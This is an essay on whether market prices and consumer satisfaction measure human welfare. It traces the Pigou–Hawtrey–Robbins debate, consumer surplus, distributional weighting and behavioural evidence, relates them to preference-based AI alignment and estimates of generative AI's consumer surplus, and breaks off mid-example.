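# Market prices and consumer satisfaction as measures of human welfare, and the consequences for preference-based AI alignment

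## The claim that prices measure welfare, and Hawtrey's two objections

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. It can't be measured directly, so economists usually estimate it from what people buy and how much they pay. AI developers now make a similar estimate when they train systems on records of which answers people chose or approved of, and treat a system as better when people choose its answers more often. People have long disputed whether choices are good evidence of welfare, and a short argument among British economists in the 1920s and early 1930s showed two of the main ways this inference can fail.

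In its everyday form, the inference starts from a purchase, such as a £4 coffee. Nobody forced the buyer to pay, and £4 would have bought other things, so the buyer must have wanted the coffee more. The buyer now has the coffee, and so must be better off.

Economists call the first half of this a revealed preference, meaning a ranking of one option above another that an observer infers from a person's choice. A stated preference is one the person reports. The inference from choice is fairly safe but narrower than it seems, because it covers only how this buyer ranked the options that the buyer knew about and could afford at that time and place. The second half, from "wanted it more" to "better off", is a different sort of claim, and seeing someone pay £4 does not establish it.

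### Pigou's measuring rod

Alfred Marshall, professor of economics at Cambridge, argued in *Principles of Economics* that economists can measure a desire only through the behaviour it produces, and that the most useful measure is the price a person will pay to fulfil it. His pupil and successor, Arthur Cecil Pigou, built a theory of public policy on that idea in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920).

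Pigou had set out the foundations eight years earlier in *Wealth and Welfare* (1912). In the opening pages (excerpted by Blackwell's), he treats welfare as another word for good and, quoting the philosopher G. E. Moore, says that nobody can define good by breaking it into parts. His "welfare" is therefore wider than one person's well-being, and often means the good of a whole society. He needed only two propositions about it: that it consists of states of consciousness, so a house or a loaf of bread is not itself welfare even if it benefits its owner, and that there can be more or less of it.

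Economic welfare is the part of welfare that an economist can bring "directly or indirectly into relation with the measuring-rod of money". Pigou admitted that the boundary is vague, since it depends on whether "can" means "can easily" or "can with violent straining". He also insisted that the part is small. It includes only the satisfaction people get from earning and spending money, meaning the contentment they feel when a want is met. It leaves out how the job or the purchase affects their character.

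Pigou valued more than pleasure. Aldrich (2023), in *Good, Economic Welfare, and the National Dividend*, traces his views to neglected essays on ethics, where Pigou listed several things that make a state of mind good: pleasure, good will, love, the character of a person's ideals, their attitude towards beautiful people and things, and their enthusiasm for their purposes. On Aldrich's reading, Pigou devoted a separate science to economic satisfaction because he thought it was the only component anyone could measure, and he never claimed that it was the most valuable.

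Even that component he could measure only at one remove. The money a person will offer for a thing, Pigou wrote, measures how strongly the person desires it. It does not directly measure the satisfaction that follows. Suppose someone would pay at most £20 for a concert and £10 for a meal. Those two figures are the person's willingness to pay, and they suggest a desire for the concert twice as strong as the desire for the meal. To conclude that the concert will also give twice the satisfaction, an economist needs a further condition:

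desire for concert ÷ desire for meal = satisfaction from concert ÷ satisfaction from meal

Pigou gave two reasons why this can fail. People often mispredict what they will enjoy. Even when they predict correctly, a pleasure does not always motivate them in proportion to its size, a point he took from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick.

He nonetheless thought that economists could mostly ignore the gap. He reasoned that people want food, clothing and other ordinary goods as a means to satisfaction, so they will want them in proportion to the satisfaction they expect. That is plausible for bread, and it addresses Sidgwick's worry about the will. The argument leaves out misprediction, though, since people can be wrong about how much satisfaction a good will bring.

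Pigou allowed one large exception, for choices over time. People prefer a satisfaction now to an equal satisfaction later, even when the later one is certain. He attributed this to a defective "telescopic faculty" that makes people see future pleasures on a reduced scale. In his example, a person discounts certain future satisfactions at 5 per cent a year. That person will work for a satisfaction next year only if it is at least 1.05 times as large as the one the same effort would bring today. For a satisfaction ten years away, the figure is 1.05 to the tenth power, or about 1.63. The person will therefore turn down a certain satisfaction ten years away that is 1.5 times as large as the present one, and will end up with less satisfaction over a lifetime. Pigou concluded that government should protect forests, fisheries and coal seams against buyers and sellers who undervalue the future.

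### Why a gain in money terms is probably a gain

If economic welfare is only a part of welfare, a policy could raise that part and lower the rest. Pigou took this possibility seriously and gave examples. A museum and a public bar may yield equal satisfaction but have very different effects on the people who visit them. A factory may produce more cloth than cottage workshops did but also create conflict between employers and workers.

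Pigou answered with an argument from probability, which he had worked out in a memorandum for a royal commission on the Poor Laws, the British system of poor relief. As Aldrich reconstructs it, Pigou reasoned that the effects nobody can measure are as likely to reinforce the measured effect as to oppose it. So when economists find that a policy raises economic welfare, they may presume that it raises total welfare too, and anyone who rejects this in a particular case must provide specific evidence against it. The presumption covers only the direction of the total effect, since its size may be quite different.

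The logic is sound, but the presumption is weak when a policy's non-economic effects could be large. Suppose a policy raises economic welfare by one unit, and its other effects on welfare follow a bell curve centred on zero. If the standard deviation of those other effects is one unit, total welfare rises with a probability of about 84 per cent. If it is ten units, the probability is about 54 per cent. Pigou made the general point that the presumption is strongest where the non-economic effects are likely to be small.

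The problem is harder when the unmeasured effects are related to the measured ones. If a casino earns more because its customers have become less able to stop gambling, the same change raises its earnings and harms the customers, so the unmeasured effect is no longer as likely to be good as bad. Pigou's exception for contrary evidence covers such a case in principle, but the objector has to prove a harm for which the economist has no measuring rod.

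### The chain from price to good

Put together, the inference from what people pay to how well their lives go has four steps:

1. From price to strength of desire. A person who pays more for one thing than for another wants it more.
2. From desire to satisfaction. The thing that the person wants more will satisfy the person more.
3. From satisfaction to good. More satisfaction means a better life, or a better state of affairs.
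4. From one person to many. An economist can add up the results for different people and get a total that means something.

Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. A shop's sales records, for example, can help test whether prices reflect desire, but they can't test any of the later steps.

A pound does not measure the same amount of satisfaction in a rich person as in a poor one, which makes it difficult to add up satisfaction across people. Pigou faced this difficulty early, in a 1904 article on a proposed tariff on farm produce, which Aldrich describes. He assumed that a person's satisfaction y rises with the logarithm of income x, so that y = K log(x/A), where A is the income that buys the bare necessities and K is a constant. The satisfaction from one extra pound is then roughly K/x, so it shrinks as income grows. Using rough guesses at the incomes involved, he estimated that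 taking £1 from the average man and giving it to the average landlord would create only a fifth as much satisfaction as it destroyed, even though the transfer nets out to zero in money.

### Hawtrey's objections

Ralph Hawtrey, a career economist at the British Treasury, studied at Cambridge when Moore's philosophy was most influential there, and he kept to Moore's ethics all his life. In *The Economic Problem* (1926), he attacked two different steps in the inference from market prices to welfare.

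His first objection was that buyers are poor judges of what will serve them. Someone can want a thing badly, pay a high price for it, and get little satisfaction from it. Hawtrey returned to the theme in *Right Policy*, a late book that he never published and the subject of Hirai (2013), in *Hawtrey*. A dealer becomes skilled by buying and selling for a living, and the ordinary consumer lacks that skill. There is therefore no reason to assume that the outcome reflects what the consumer would have chosen with a dealer's knowledge.

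The second objection is that some satisfactions are bad. It is more radical than the first, because it would hold even if every buyer had perfect foresight. If some satisfactions are bad, a sum of satisfactions is not a sum of welfare, because it adds items that should be subtracted. Suppose one man gets ten units of satisfaction from teaching his daughter to swim and another gets ten from humiliating a waiter. The total is twenty, but on Hawtrey's view the second ten should not count as positive. He wanted economists to use a conception of welfare that covers, in a phrase that Aldrich quotes, "all those experiences which possess ethical value in themselves".

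Even if both objections are correct, they do not supply a better measure of welfare, and Hawtrey struggled to offer one. He wrote in *Right Policy* that the cash value of a work of art or thought has very little bearing on its merit, which seems right, since many painters now in museums sold little in their lifetimes. He thought people could instead recognise the good by intuition. But Hirai complains that Hawtrey never clearly explained how anyone could close the gap between market value and intrinsic value, and that he largely left readers to decide what the right ends are.

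### Two replies

Pigou answered in a footnote to the third edition of *The Economics of Welfare* (1929). He accepted that satisfactions vary in goodness and denied that he had ever overlooked it. One can say, as Hawtrey did, that one of two equal satisfactions contains more good than the other, or that both are equally good as satisfactions but have different effects on the quality of the people who enjoy them. Pigou called the choice between these descriptions "chiefly a matter of words".

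Pigou's earlier writing supports him, at least on what he believed. In a 1906 footnote that Aldrich cites, published twenty years before Hawtrey's book, Pigou suggested that China might be better off if all the opium it consumed were subtracted from its national income. In an article the same year, he allowed that a person may be the best judge of what he does want, but denied that he is the best judge of what he ought to want. Aldrich concludes that Pigou and Hawtrey would both have condemned opium-eating, in different words. Whether their two ways of condemning it are equivalent depends on whether a satisfaction can be bad even when it changes nobody's character.

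The other reply came from the London economist Lionel Robbins, in *An Essay on the Nature & Significance of Economic Science* (1932). Robbins did not dispute that some satisfactions are bad, but he denied that an economist, as an economist, could say so. To find out how the price of pork responds to supply and demand, he argued, one can ask people how much they would buy at each price, or watch them in the market. Neither method can settle whether it is wrong to value pork at all, though that belief has shaped the conduct of whole peoples. Robbins saw a "logical gulf" between claims about what people value and claims about what they ought to value. He imagined Hawtrey as secretary to a committee made up of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. He thought the committee would never agree on a report about the ethics of usury, but might well produce one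 on the practical results of regulating the rate of discount, though Lenin might dissent.

The joke makes a reasonable case for a division of labour, but it leaves almost no defence of prices as a measure of welfare. If economics cannot establish what is good, it cannot establish that a market outcome is good either, and Robbins accepted this. He wrote that even when demand is fully satisfied, nothing follows about whether the situation is desirable: "Equilibrium is just equilibrium." He pointed out to another critic, J. A. Hobson, that his approach removes from economics any presumption that "the valuations of the market-place are ethically respectable". By the same reasoning, he held that comparing or adding the satisfactions of different people requires a value judgement.

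Robbins's gulf also does not affect Hawtrey's first objection. Whether buyers get the satisfaction they expected is a question of fact, and someone could check by asking them a month later.

### Three theories of what welfare is

The strength of each objection depends on what welfare is, and philosophers disagree about that. Heathwood, in *Welfare*, asks what makes a life good or bad for the person living it. The answers fall into three main families.

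One theory of welfare is hedonism, which holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that the person experiences it as pleasant. Sumner (1996) separates this theory from two other doctrines called hedonism, the psychological claim that people always act for the sake of pleasure and the ethical claim that pleasure is the only thing of value. The second is the desire theory. In its simplest form, according to Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, it holds that what is good in itself for people is getting what they want, and most of its defenders add that the stronger the desire, the greater the benefit. The desire must in fact be met, but the person need not feel anything as a result. Objective theories, the third kind, hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship or achievement, make a life better even for someone who neither wants nor enjoys them.

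The three theories can disagree about a single purchase. Suppose a collector has £2,000 to spend and wants a letter in Charles Darwin's own hand more than anything else on sale. A dealer offers him two letters at that price. One is a long, charming letter about finches that would delight him for years, but it is a forgery that nobody will ever detect. The other is genuine, but it is three lines about a boot repair and would give him little pleasure. For the same money, he could take a biology course that he does not want and would not much enjoy, but that would leave him understanding what Darwin discovered. Hedonism favours the forgery. The desire theory favours the genuine letter, since only that gives him what he wants. An objective theory that ranks knowledge highly favours the course. If he buys the forgery, the sale is recorded at £2,000, just as a sale of the genuine letter would be.

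The three theories also need different steps of the chain. For a hedonist, the step from satisfaction to the person's own good is true almost by definition, and the weak point is whether wanting a thing predicts enjoying it. Hawtrey's first objection does the damage there. A desire theorist can leave felt satisfaction out and go straight from desire to good, which is one reason why the theory suits economists: willingness to pay then comes much closer to measuring welfare itself. It is awkward all the same that the collector who pays for the forgery has not got what he wanted. On an objective theory neither wanting nor enjoying is enough, and both of Hawtrey's objections stand. (The man who humiliates the waiter is a harder case, because his satisfaction might be good for him and still make the world worse.)

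Preference-based alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act well by training them to satisfy human preferences, relies on the same chain of inferences. A person compares two answers from a system and picks one. Developers take the pick as a sign of what the person prefers, and the preference as a sign of what will serve the person. They then combine many people's picks, usually through a program called a reward model, into a score that the system learns to raise. The answers have no price, so developers rely on the pick alone where Pigou relied on the price.

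## From market prices to a total of benefits

An economist who knows only the price of a coffee knows little about how much the buyer gains from it. The buyer must have valued the coffee at its price or more, possibly far more. To turn prices into a total of benefits, economists estimate the most each buyer would have paid, subtract what the buyer paid, and add up the results. Adding them up requires an assumption about how much a dollar matters to different people, and economists have argued over that assumption for about a century.

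### What one buyer gains

Suppose a woman would pay up to $5 for her first coffee of the day, $4 for a second, $3 for a third and $2 for a fourth. The café charges $3 a cup, so she buys three cups for $9. She would have paid up to $5 + $4 + $3 = $12 for them. The $3 difference is her consumer surplus: $2 from the first cup, $1 from the second and nothing from the third.

The price equals her valuation of the last cup only. If the café cuts it to $2, she buys four cups and spends $8, less than before, but her surplus doubles to $3 + $2 + $1 + $0 = $6. Anyone who judged her benefit by her spending would wrongly conclude that it had fallen.

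Marshall used tea to make the point in *Principles of Economics*. At 2 shillings a pound, his imagined buyer takes 10 pounds a year, because the tenth is just worth 2 shillings to him and an eleventh would be worth less. Yet he might have given 10 shillings for a single pound rather than have no tea all year. Marshall also listed what the buyer would pay for various amounts. By that list, the buyer's surplus on the sixth to tenth pounds alone is 55 old pence, more than the price of two pounds of tea.

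### Paying to get a thing, and being paid to give it up

There are two ways to put a sum on what a good is worth to someone. One is to ask how much money an economist could take from her, once she has the good, before she was back to being only as well off as she started. This is the compensating variation, and it equals the most she would pay. The other is to ask how much money, given to her instead of the good, would leave her as well off as the good would have. This is the equivalent variation, and it equals the least she would accept to go without. (If a change takes away something she already has, the labels swap: the compensating variation is then the least she would accept, and the equivalent variation is the most she would pay to keep it.)

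For a coffee, the two sums should be almost the same. For something important they can be far apart, because her income limits what she can pay but not what she can ask for. For example, a medicine might give a patient the same well-being from any income as twice that income would give her without it. If she lives on $1,000 a month, she would pay up to $500 a month for the medicine, since $500 with it is as good as $1,000 without. To give it up she would want $1,000 a month, since she would need $2,000 without the medicine to be as well off as she is on $1,000 with it. Economists also find gaps for cheap goods, which income can't explain.

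John Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, defined consumer surplus as the second kind of sum, the compensation that consumers would need to stay just as satisfied after a good disappeared from sale. He added that this is close, but not exactly equal, to the area under an ordinary demand curve.

Sales records rarely contain either sum, since a purchase shows only that the buyer's maximum was at least the price. Researchers who want the maximum have to ask for it, and some design the question so that people gain nothing by misstating it. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised AI models, participants talked to four AI assistants and bid for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then picked one assistant at random. Participants who bid at least what the service cost the researchers to provide got the subscription at that cost, and the rest got nothing.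 The bid decides whether a participant buys but doesn't affect what he pays, so he does best by bidding his true maximum. If he values the subscription at $5 but bids $3, he misses the chance to buy it when the cost is $4. If he bids $8, he may have to pay $7.

### When the bidders have different incomes

Suppose two people want the last seat on a flight. One has an income of $200,000 and would pay up to $100, while the other has an income of $20,000 and would pay up to $40. An auction gives the seat to the richer person, which is also the outcome with the greater benefit if benefit is measured in dollars.

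Now assume that the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to income, so that a dollar does ten times as much for the poorer bidder. For small sums, each person's gain is then proportional to the bid divided by income:

richer bidder: 100 ÷ 200,000 = 0.0005

poorer bidder: 40 ÷ 20,000 = 0.002

The poorer bidder would gain four times as much from the seat, and does not get it.

Marshall observed that a clerk on £100 a year will walk to work in heavier rain than a clerk on £300. When both do pay twopence for a ride, the poorer clerk gives up more for the same price.

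In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou concluded that moving income from a rich person to a poor person "of similar temperament" must increase total satisfaction, because it meets more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones. He added the condition that the transfer must not shrink the national income. He also thought the rich would lose less than one might expect, since much of their satisfaction comes from being richer than other people, which they would still be if all large incomes fell together.

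One reply is that the rich have learned to get more out of money. Pigou granted that people who have long been poor may spend a sudden windfall foolishly, but he argued that this passes if the higher income lasts, and that in time, perhaps with a new generation, people develop the capacity to enjoy it. This answer covers only differences in upbringing, and Pigou conceded that if the rich were inherently better at turning income into satisfaction, the case for transfers would be seriously doubtful.

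### The compensation test

Robbins held that nobody can compare two people's satisfactions without making a value judgement. Hicks agreed, and compared the problem to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers that all work on different principles. An economist can't combine the readings without weighting them, and has no good reason to prefer any one set of weights. Hicks pointed out that equal weights are just one possible set.

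Hicks avoided the problem of comparing different people's satisfaction by looking for improvements that don't require it. If a change makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, it is a gain however their levels of satisfaction compare. Almost no real reform meets this condition, because any change in prices helps people on one side of a market and hurts people on the other.

The economist Nicholas Kaldor therefore proposed a weaker test, and Hicks adopted it. A reform passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay.

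Suppose the poorer traveller already holds the seat, and the airline reassigns it to the richer one. The richer traveller gains $100 and the poorer one loses about $40, so the change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, which requires only that the richer traveller could compensate the poorer one, not that he does. If he hands over $50, both are better off. If he keeps his money, then on the assumption about income above, the loss of satisfaction is four times the gain.

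Hicks wrote that reformers had usually not paid compensation, and so economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". But he would not say that they should always pay, because he thought this was a question of distribution, on which people's interests conflict and no principle could win general acceptance. He asked economists to consider each reform together with a scheme for compensating its losers, and to count any production lost through the scheme. He expected some reforms with small gains to fail once this loss was counted.

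The gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up causes another difficulty. Suppose a householder would pay at most $500 for quiet nights but would not give them up for less than $1,000, and night flights are worth $700 to an airline. If the householder starts with a right to quiet, the airline won't pay the $1,000 needed to buy it, and if the airline starts with a right to fly, the householder won't pay the $700 needed to stop the flights. Neither change passes the test, so the test's result depends on who held the right to begin with.

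### Pigou's answer to the doubt about comparison

Pigou (1951) returned to the question near the end of his career in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, though he said he had not read most of the recent literature. He conceded that satisfactions are not measurable and that money helps us compare only small parts of them. A man with £1,000 a year can reasonably expect about twice as much satisfaction from spending an extra £2 on one thing as from spending an extra £1 on another. But nobody thinks that his whole income gives him only a thousand times the satisfaction of his last pound.

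Pigou argued that satisfactions can be compared even if they can't be measured. A person can judge that one pain is worse than another without putting a number on either, and it makes sense to say that one person is happier than another in the same way. But it is hard to find out who is happier. A person's choices give some evidence of how his own satisfactions compare, but no one chooses between having his own satisfaction and having someone else's. Pigou considered a parent who chooses between treats for two sons, but set the case aside because the parent, like the economist, has to work out how to compare two people's satisfactions.

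He argued from analogy. Large groups of people are much alike, on average, in the features that anyone can test, so they are probably alike in the ones that nobody can test, including how much satisfaction they get from a given amount of goods. He admitted that he could not prove this, but wrote that nobody can prove that other people exist either, and yet everybody is sure of it. He put the burden of proof on the doubter and limited his claim to representative members of groups, such as the citizens of Birmingham and the citizens of Leeds.

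This argument seems persuasive about the direction of the effect. If people on $20,000 and people on $200,000 are broadly similar, an extra dollar very probably does more for the first group. But the argument can't support "four times as much", as Pigou also saw. He called it meaningless to say that the curve relating income to the satisfaction from an extra pound is a rectangular hyperbola, which is the shape that the assumption behind that figure produces. The analogy is also weaker for groups that differ in what money can do for them, such as people with and without a serious illness.

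### Weights in government appraisal

Governments have to choose between projects whether or not philosophers approve of the arithmetic. One option is to multiply each person's gain or loss by a distributional weight before adding. A common formula is

weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^η

where η, the elasticity of marginal utility, sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. Take a reference income of $50,000. With η = 1, the richer traveller's weight is 0.25 and the poorer one's is 2.5, so the bids of $100 and $40 become $25 and $100. With η = 1.5, the poorer traveller's gain is more than twelve times the richer one's. With η = 0, every weight is 1 and the bids stay as they were. Adding up plain dollars is therefore a choice of weights too, and as a description of what a dollar does for people it is less plausible than most of the others.

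None of this settles what η should be. In *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, Hammitt (2026) points out that every method of estimating how the value of income varies between people depends on strong assumptions, and concludes that officials must choose weights by judgement. He also thinks that among people with the same income, the weights are likely to be smaller for older people, partly because they have fewer years left.

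British officials follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) when they compare spending options. It treats a grant, tax or fine as a cost to the payer and an equal benefit to the recipient, so transfers cancel out of the total. Officials must still show in a separate distributional analysis which groups end up better or worse off. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed this edition's stronger encouragement to use distributional weights where relevant. London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* was less positive, saying that the edition restates the importance of distributional analysis without adding major new guidance.

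The Treasury already accepts that money matters less to richer people when it compares the present with the future. It discounts most benefits in the first 30 years at 3.5 per cent a year, but health benefits at only 1.5 per cent, because people in future will probably be richer, so an extra pound will do less for them, while an extra year of life will be worth as much as ever. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes that the elasticity of the marginal utility of consumption is 1.0, with other estimates at 1.3 and 1.5. It is a little odd to give a pound less weight because its recipient in 2050 will be richer, but to let a rich person's gain of a pound today cancel out a poor person's loss of one.

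In November 2023, the US Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guide to analysing regulations, and allowed agencies to use weights based on an elasticity of 1.4. An executive order of January 2025 directed the office to revoke that revision and reinstate the 2003 version. Under that version, agencies are asked to describe separately who gains and who loses, and are given no weights.

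A respectable argument for leaving weights out is that taxes and benefits are a better way to redistribute, so officials should choose projects by their unweighted total. If a dollar to a poor family counts ten times as much as a dollar to a rich one, a programme that costs the rich family $100 and brings the poor family $11 passes, because the weighted benefit is 110. But taxing the rich family $100 and giving the money to the poor one would do far more good. The argument works well if the government does redistribute. If it doesn't, the losers go uncompensated, like the traveller whose seat went to someone else.

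### What generative AI is worth to its users

Free digital goods are the clearest modern example of a benefit that prices miss. Generative AI is the newest of these goods, and few of its users pay for it. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) found from the card transactions of 174 million American consumers that 2.9 per cent of them paid for at least one of four major AI services in April 2026, nearly all on plans of $30 a month or less. In Britain, about one adult in twenty pays (University of Warwick, *UK consumer spending on AI now over £1 billion per year*, 2026).

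In an early estimate, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson put the American consumer surplus from AI at $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue for OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. The figures come from a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) gives the calculation behind the surplus, which multiplies an average valuation of $98 a month by 82 million users and 12 months.

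In a later, fuller study, *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a stated sum. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. The March 2026 survey had 1,908 usable answers from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers asked about accepting money rather than paying it because users already have access to the tools.

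They then fitted a curve to the share of users who would refuse each sum. The median valuation is the sum that half would refuse, and the mean is the area under the curve up to $500. The team multiplied the mean by the number of adult users and by 12 to get a yearly total. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* has since added a survey from July 2026, which puts the total at $183 billion. The total rose after March because the number of users grew, even though the average valuation fell slightly.

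| Survey | Mean per month | Median per month | US users | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $98 | – | 82 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | $2.27 or $3.39 (the paper gives both) | 99 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | about $11.40 | 115 million | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | slightly below March | – | more than in March | $183 billion |

These estimates already measure surplus, so there is no need to subtract a price. A subscriber who gives up AI for a month also saves the subscription fee, and will take that saving into account when deciding what payment to accept.

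The totals depend heavily on a minority of users. In March 2026 the mean valuation was about eleven times the median. If every user had the median valuation, the yearly surplus would be about $16 billion, not much more than the $14.2 billion that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite for worldwide consumer revenue from these tools. The $172 billion total also depends partly on the $500 cap, which the researchers fairly call conservative. Some 12 per cent of users refused even $500, and if all of them would also refuse $1,000, raising the cap to that amount would add at least $60 a month to the mean. The curve implied by the study's mean and median has such a long tail that the mean would be infinite without a cap.

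Nobody had to give anything up, either. The researchers acknowledge that people may answer a hypothetical question differently from a real one, and that those who join online panels may be keener on technology than most. They trust the change between surveys more than the level because they think any bias is probably similar each time. They also left out harms such as "digital addiction" and the loss of expertise.

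The wording also affects the result, since the question was about losing every AI tool at once. Egan and colleagues find that consumers increasingly treat the services as close substitutes, and that the major providers keep only 20 to 45 per cent of their subscribers for a year. Most people would therefore lose little if any one chatbot disappeared, even if they would lose a lot without all of them. As in the coffee example, competition holds the price down near what one more service is worth, and most of the benefit goes to users as surplus.

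Income was only weakly associated with these stated valuations, and the association was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for how people use AI. Actual payments are more skewed toward high earners. Americans who earn over $200,000 are 1.7 times as likely to pay for AI as those who earn under $50,000, and in Britain the top fifth of earners are almost twice as likely to pay as the bottom fifth. A company or a government that judged the value of AI by subscriptions would give disproportionate weight to the better off.

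### What GDP leaves out

Gross domestic product adds up what a country produces, mostly at market prices, so a free chatbot adds little to it directly, however useful it is. GDP also excludes unpaid work such as caring for children, and it can rise after a flood because people spend money on repairs. Brynjolfsson, Collis and their colleagues propose a companion measure, GDP-B (for "benefits"), which adds estimates of surplus from new and free goods. Collis reports in slides that including Facebook alone would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth between 2004 and 2017.

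Some of the missing benefit may be time. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. Households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers estimated the effect of adoption using differences in households' browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that spent more time that year on sites whose content a chatbot could replace were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later.

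Adopters spent no less time on productive tasks such as education and job searches, but their leisure browsing rose more than fourfold. Most of their ChatGPT use was around productive tasks. Blank and colleagues infer that people were getting more done in the same time, and they estimate from their model that ChatGPT made those tasks 76 to 176 per cent more efficient. The evidence for these very large effects is indirect, because the researchers saw how long people spent on each site but not what they accomplished. They also had no data from phones. They count the extra leisure browsing as a gain, which assumes that people choose their online leisure well, and studies of social media users give some reason to doubt that.

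*Accounting for free goods in GDP* puts the $97 billion surplus at about 0.33 per cent of GDP. This gives a sense of scale, but surplus and GDP measure different things. GDP also leaves out the surplus on other goods, such as bread and tap water, and nobody knows how large the total surplus across all goods is.

### The case for measuring in money

Despite these problems, money measures have advantages that are hard to find elsewhere. They use observable data, so Egan and colleagues could study 114 billion transactions without asking anyone a question. Money also puts unlike things on one scale. An official choosing between a quieter road and a shorter wait at a clinic needs some rate of exchange between them, and willingness to pay at least takes that rate from the people affected. Hicks called the alternative, in which the investigator decides what is good for society, "the way of the prophet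 and the social reformer".

Above all, paying involves a sacrifice. Someone who spends $30 a month on a chatbot gives up $30 worth of other things, and so has a reason to consider whether it is worth it. Ticking "very satisfied" on a form involves no sacrifice, and neither does judging which of two AI answers is better, as people do in the many comparisons that developers add up.

Few measures have all of these advantages. Card records involve real sacrifice, but they show only prices, so the surplus still has to be estimated. The surveys of AI users estimate the surplus directly, but respondents don't give anything up. Bids like those in *PRISM-X* involve real sacrifice and estimate the surplus directly, but only for small stakes and for people who have joined an experiment.

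Even a good measure of willingness to pay may be a poor guide to how people feel. *LifeVal* (2026), which tests AI models on everyday consumer tasks, surveyed what people would pay for AI help with various activities. It compared the resulting ranking with household spending, the wages of people who do such work for a living, and the emotions that people report during each activity. The match was only moderate, with an R² of about 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Some of the mismatch may arise because official spending categories mix goods with services. But people's emotions during an activity, good or bad, did not consistently predict what they would pay for help with it.

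## First objection: people choose by mistake

Hawtrey's first objection to market prices as a measure of welfare was that buyers misjudge what will serve them. Economists have since tested this with gym records, pension plans, mail-order returns and payments to leave Facebook. Some of these studies found mistakes, while others found only that people choose inconsistently, follow the crowd, or knowingly put something ahead of their own happiness. Those other findings don't show that anyone was mistaken, but they also give reason to doubt prices as a guide to welfare.

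### What a choice depends on

A diner with a nut allergy orders the cake instead of the fruit salad because she mistakenly believes the cake has no nuts. An observer who infers preferences from orders will conclude that she would rather have nuts than fruit. The philosopher Daniel Hausman makes the general point in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that a choice results from both what a person wants and what she believes about the options, so an observer can infer what she wants only by assuming something about what she believes. Economists usually assume that buyers know what they are buying.

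Even a well-informed choice may not aim at the chooser's own good. In "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. Suppose two neighbours each give £50 to a flood appeal. The first has been lying awake thinking about the victims and feels better after giving. Sen calls this sympathy, and the gift is partly for the giver's own benefit. The second expects to be £50 worse off and gives because she thinks she ought to. Sen calls this commitment, which he defined as choosing an act that one believes will bring less personal welfare than another available act. Neither neighbour has made a mistake, and the charity's records show identical payments, but only the first neighbour's payment is evidence that the giver benefited.

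Psychologists also distinguish between two senses of "utility". In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin use "decision utility" for the weight an outcome has in a choice, and "experienced utility" for how good or bad the outcome feels as the person lives through it. In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman and other colleagues had volunteers hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. Another trial began the same way, but the volunteers kept a hand in the water for 30 more seconds while it warmed by about one degree and stayed unpleasant. Most then chose to repeat the longer trial, which involved more pain but ended better. People seem to choose by a memory that gives the ending too much weight.

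For a hedonist that is plainly an error, but others doubt that experienced utility is the right standard. In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, Hausman (2010) criticises the view that welfare is a sum of momentary pleasures, and argues that economists are better off measuring welfare by the satisfaction of preferences than by happiness. This is consistent with his point about belief, since he can doubt that choices reveal preferences and still think that preferences matter. The best evidence of error would therefore show people failing at what they themselves were trying to do, because such evidence would not depend on any theory of welfare.

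### Gym members who overpay

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) uses contract and daily attendance records from three New England health clubs, covering 7,752 members over about three years. At the two more expensive clubs, a monthly contract cost $70 to $85 and renewed automatically until the customer cancelled. An annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee and expired at the end of the year. A pass for ten visits cost $100, so a monthly contract at $80 was cheaper than the pass only for someone who went more than eight times a month.

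The 866 people who began on a monthly contract without an employer's subsidy went to the gym an average of 4.4 times a month in their first six months. They paid about $17 a visit, and 80 per cent of them would have paid less with passes. Those who joined early enough for the economists to follow most of their membership spent an average of $1,423, which was $614 more than they would have spent with passes.

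Gym members seem to have overestimated how often they would go. In a small survey of 48 people at a Californian shopping mall, gym users expected to go 9.5 times in the coming month, while the average in the clubs' records was 4.17. These were different people, so the comparison is rough. But the monthly contract is the better deal at 9.5 visits, and when told to suppose that they would go only five times a month, 30 of the 48 respondents preferred the pass. An economist who saw only the contracts and assumed that members knew their own habits would have inferred that they went at least twice a week.

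A defender of the members could say that they bought the contract to push themselves. Once a member has paid the fee each visit is free, and someone who knows that she is lazy may reasonably pay extra for that. To test this, DellaVigna and Malmendier used a model of present bias, in which a person multiplies every future cost and benefit by a factor β below 1. Suppose β is 0.7, and a workout costs 8 units of effort on the day and brings 10 units of health later. On Sunday, the whole of Monday's workout lies in the future, and it looks worthwhile:

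0.7 × (10 − 8) = 1.4

On Monday the effort counts in full, and it doesn't:

(0.7 × 10) − 8 = −1

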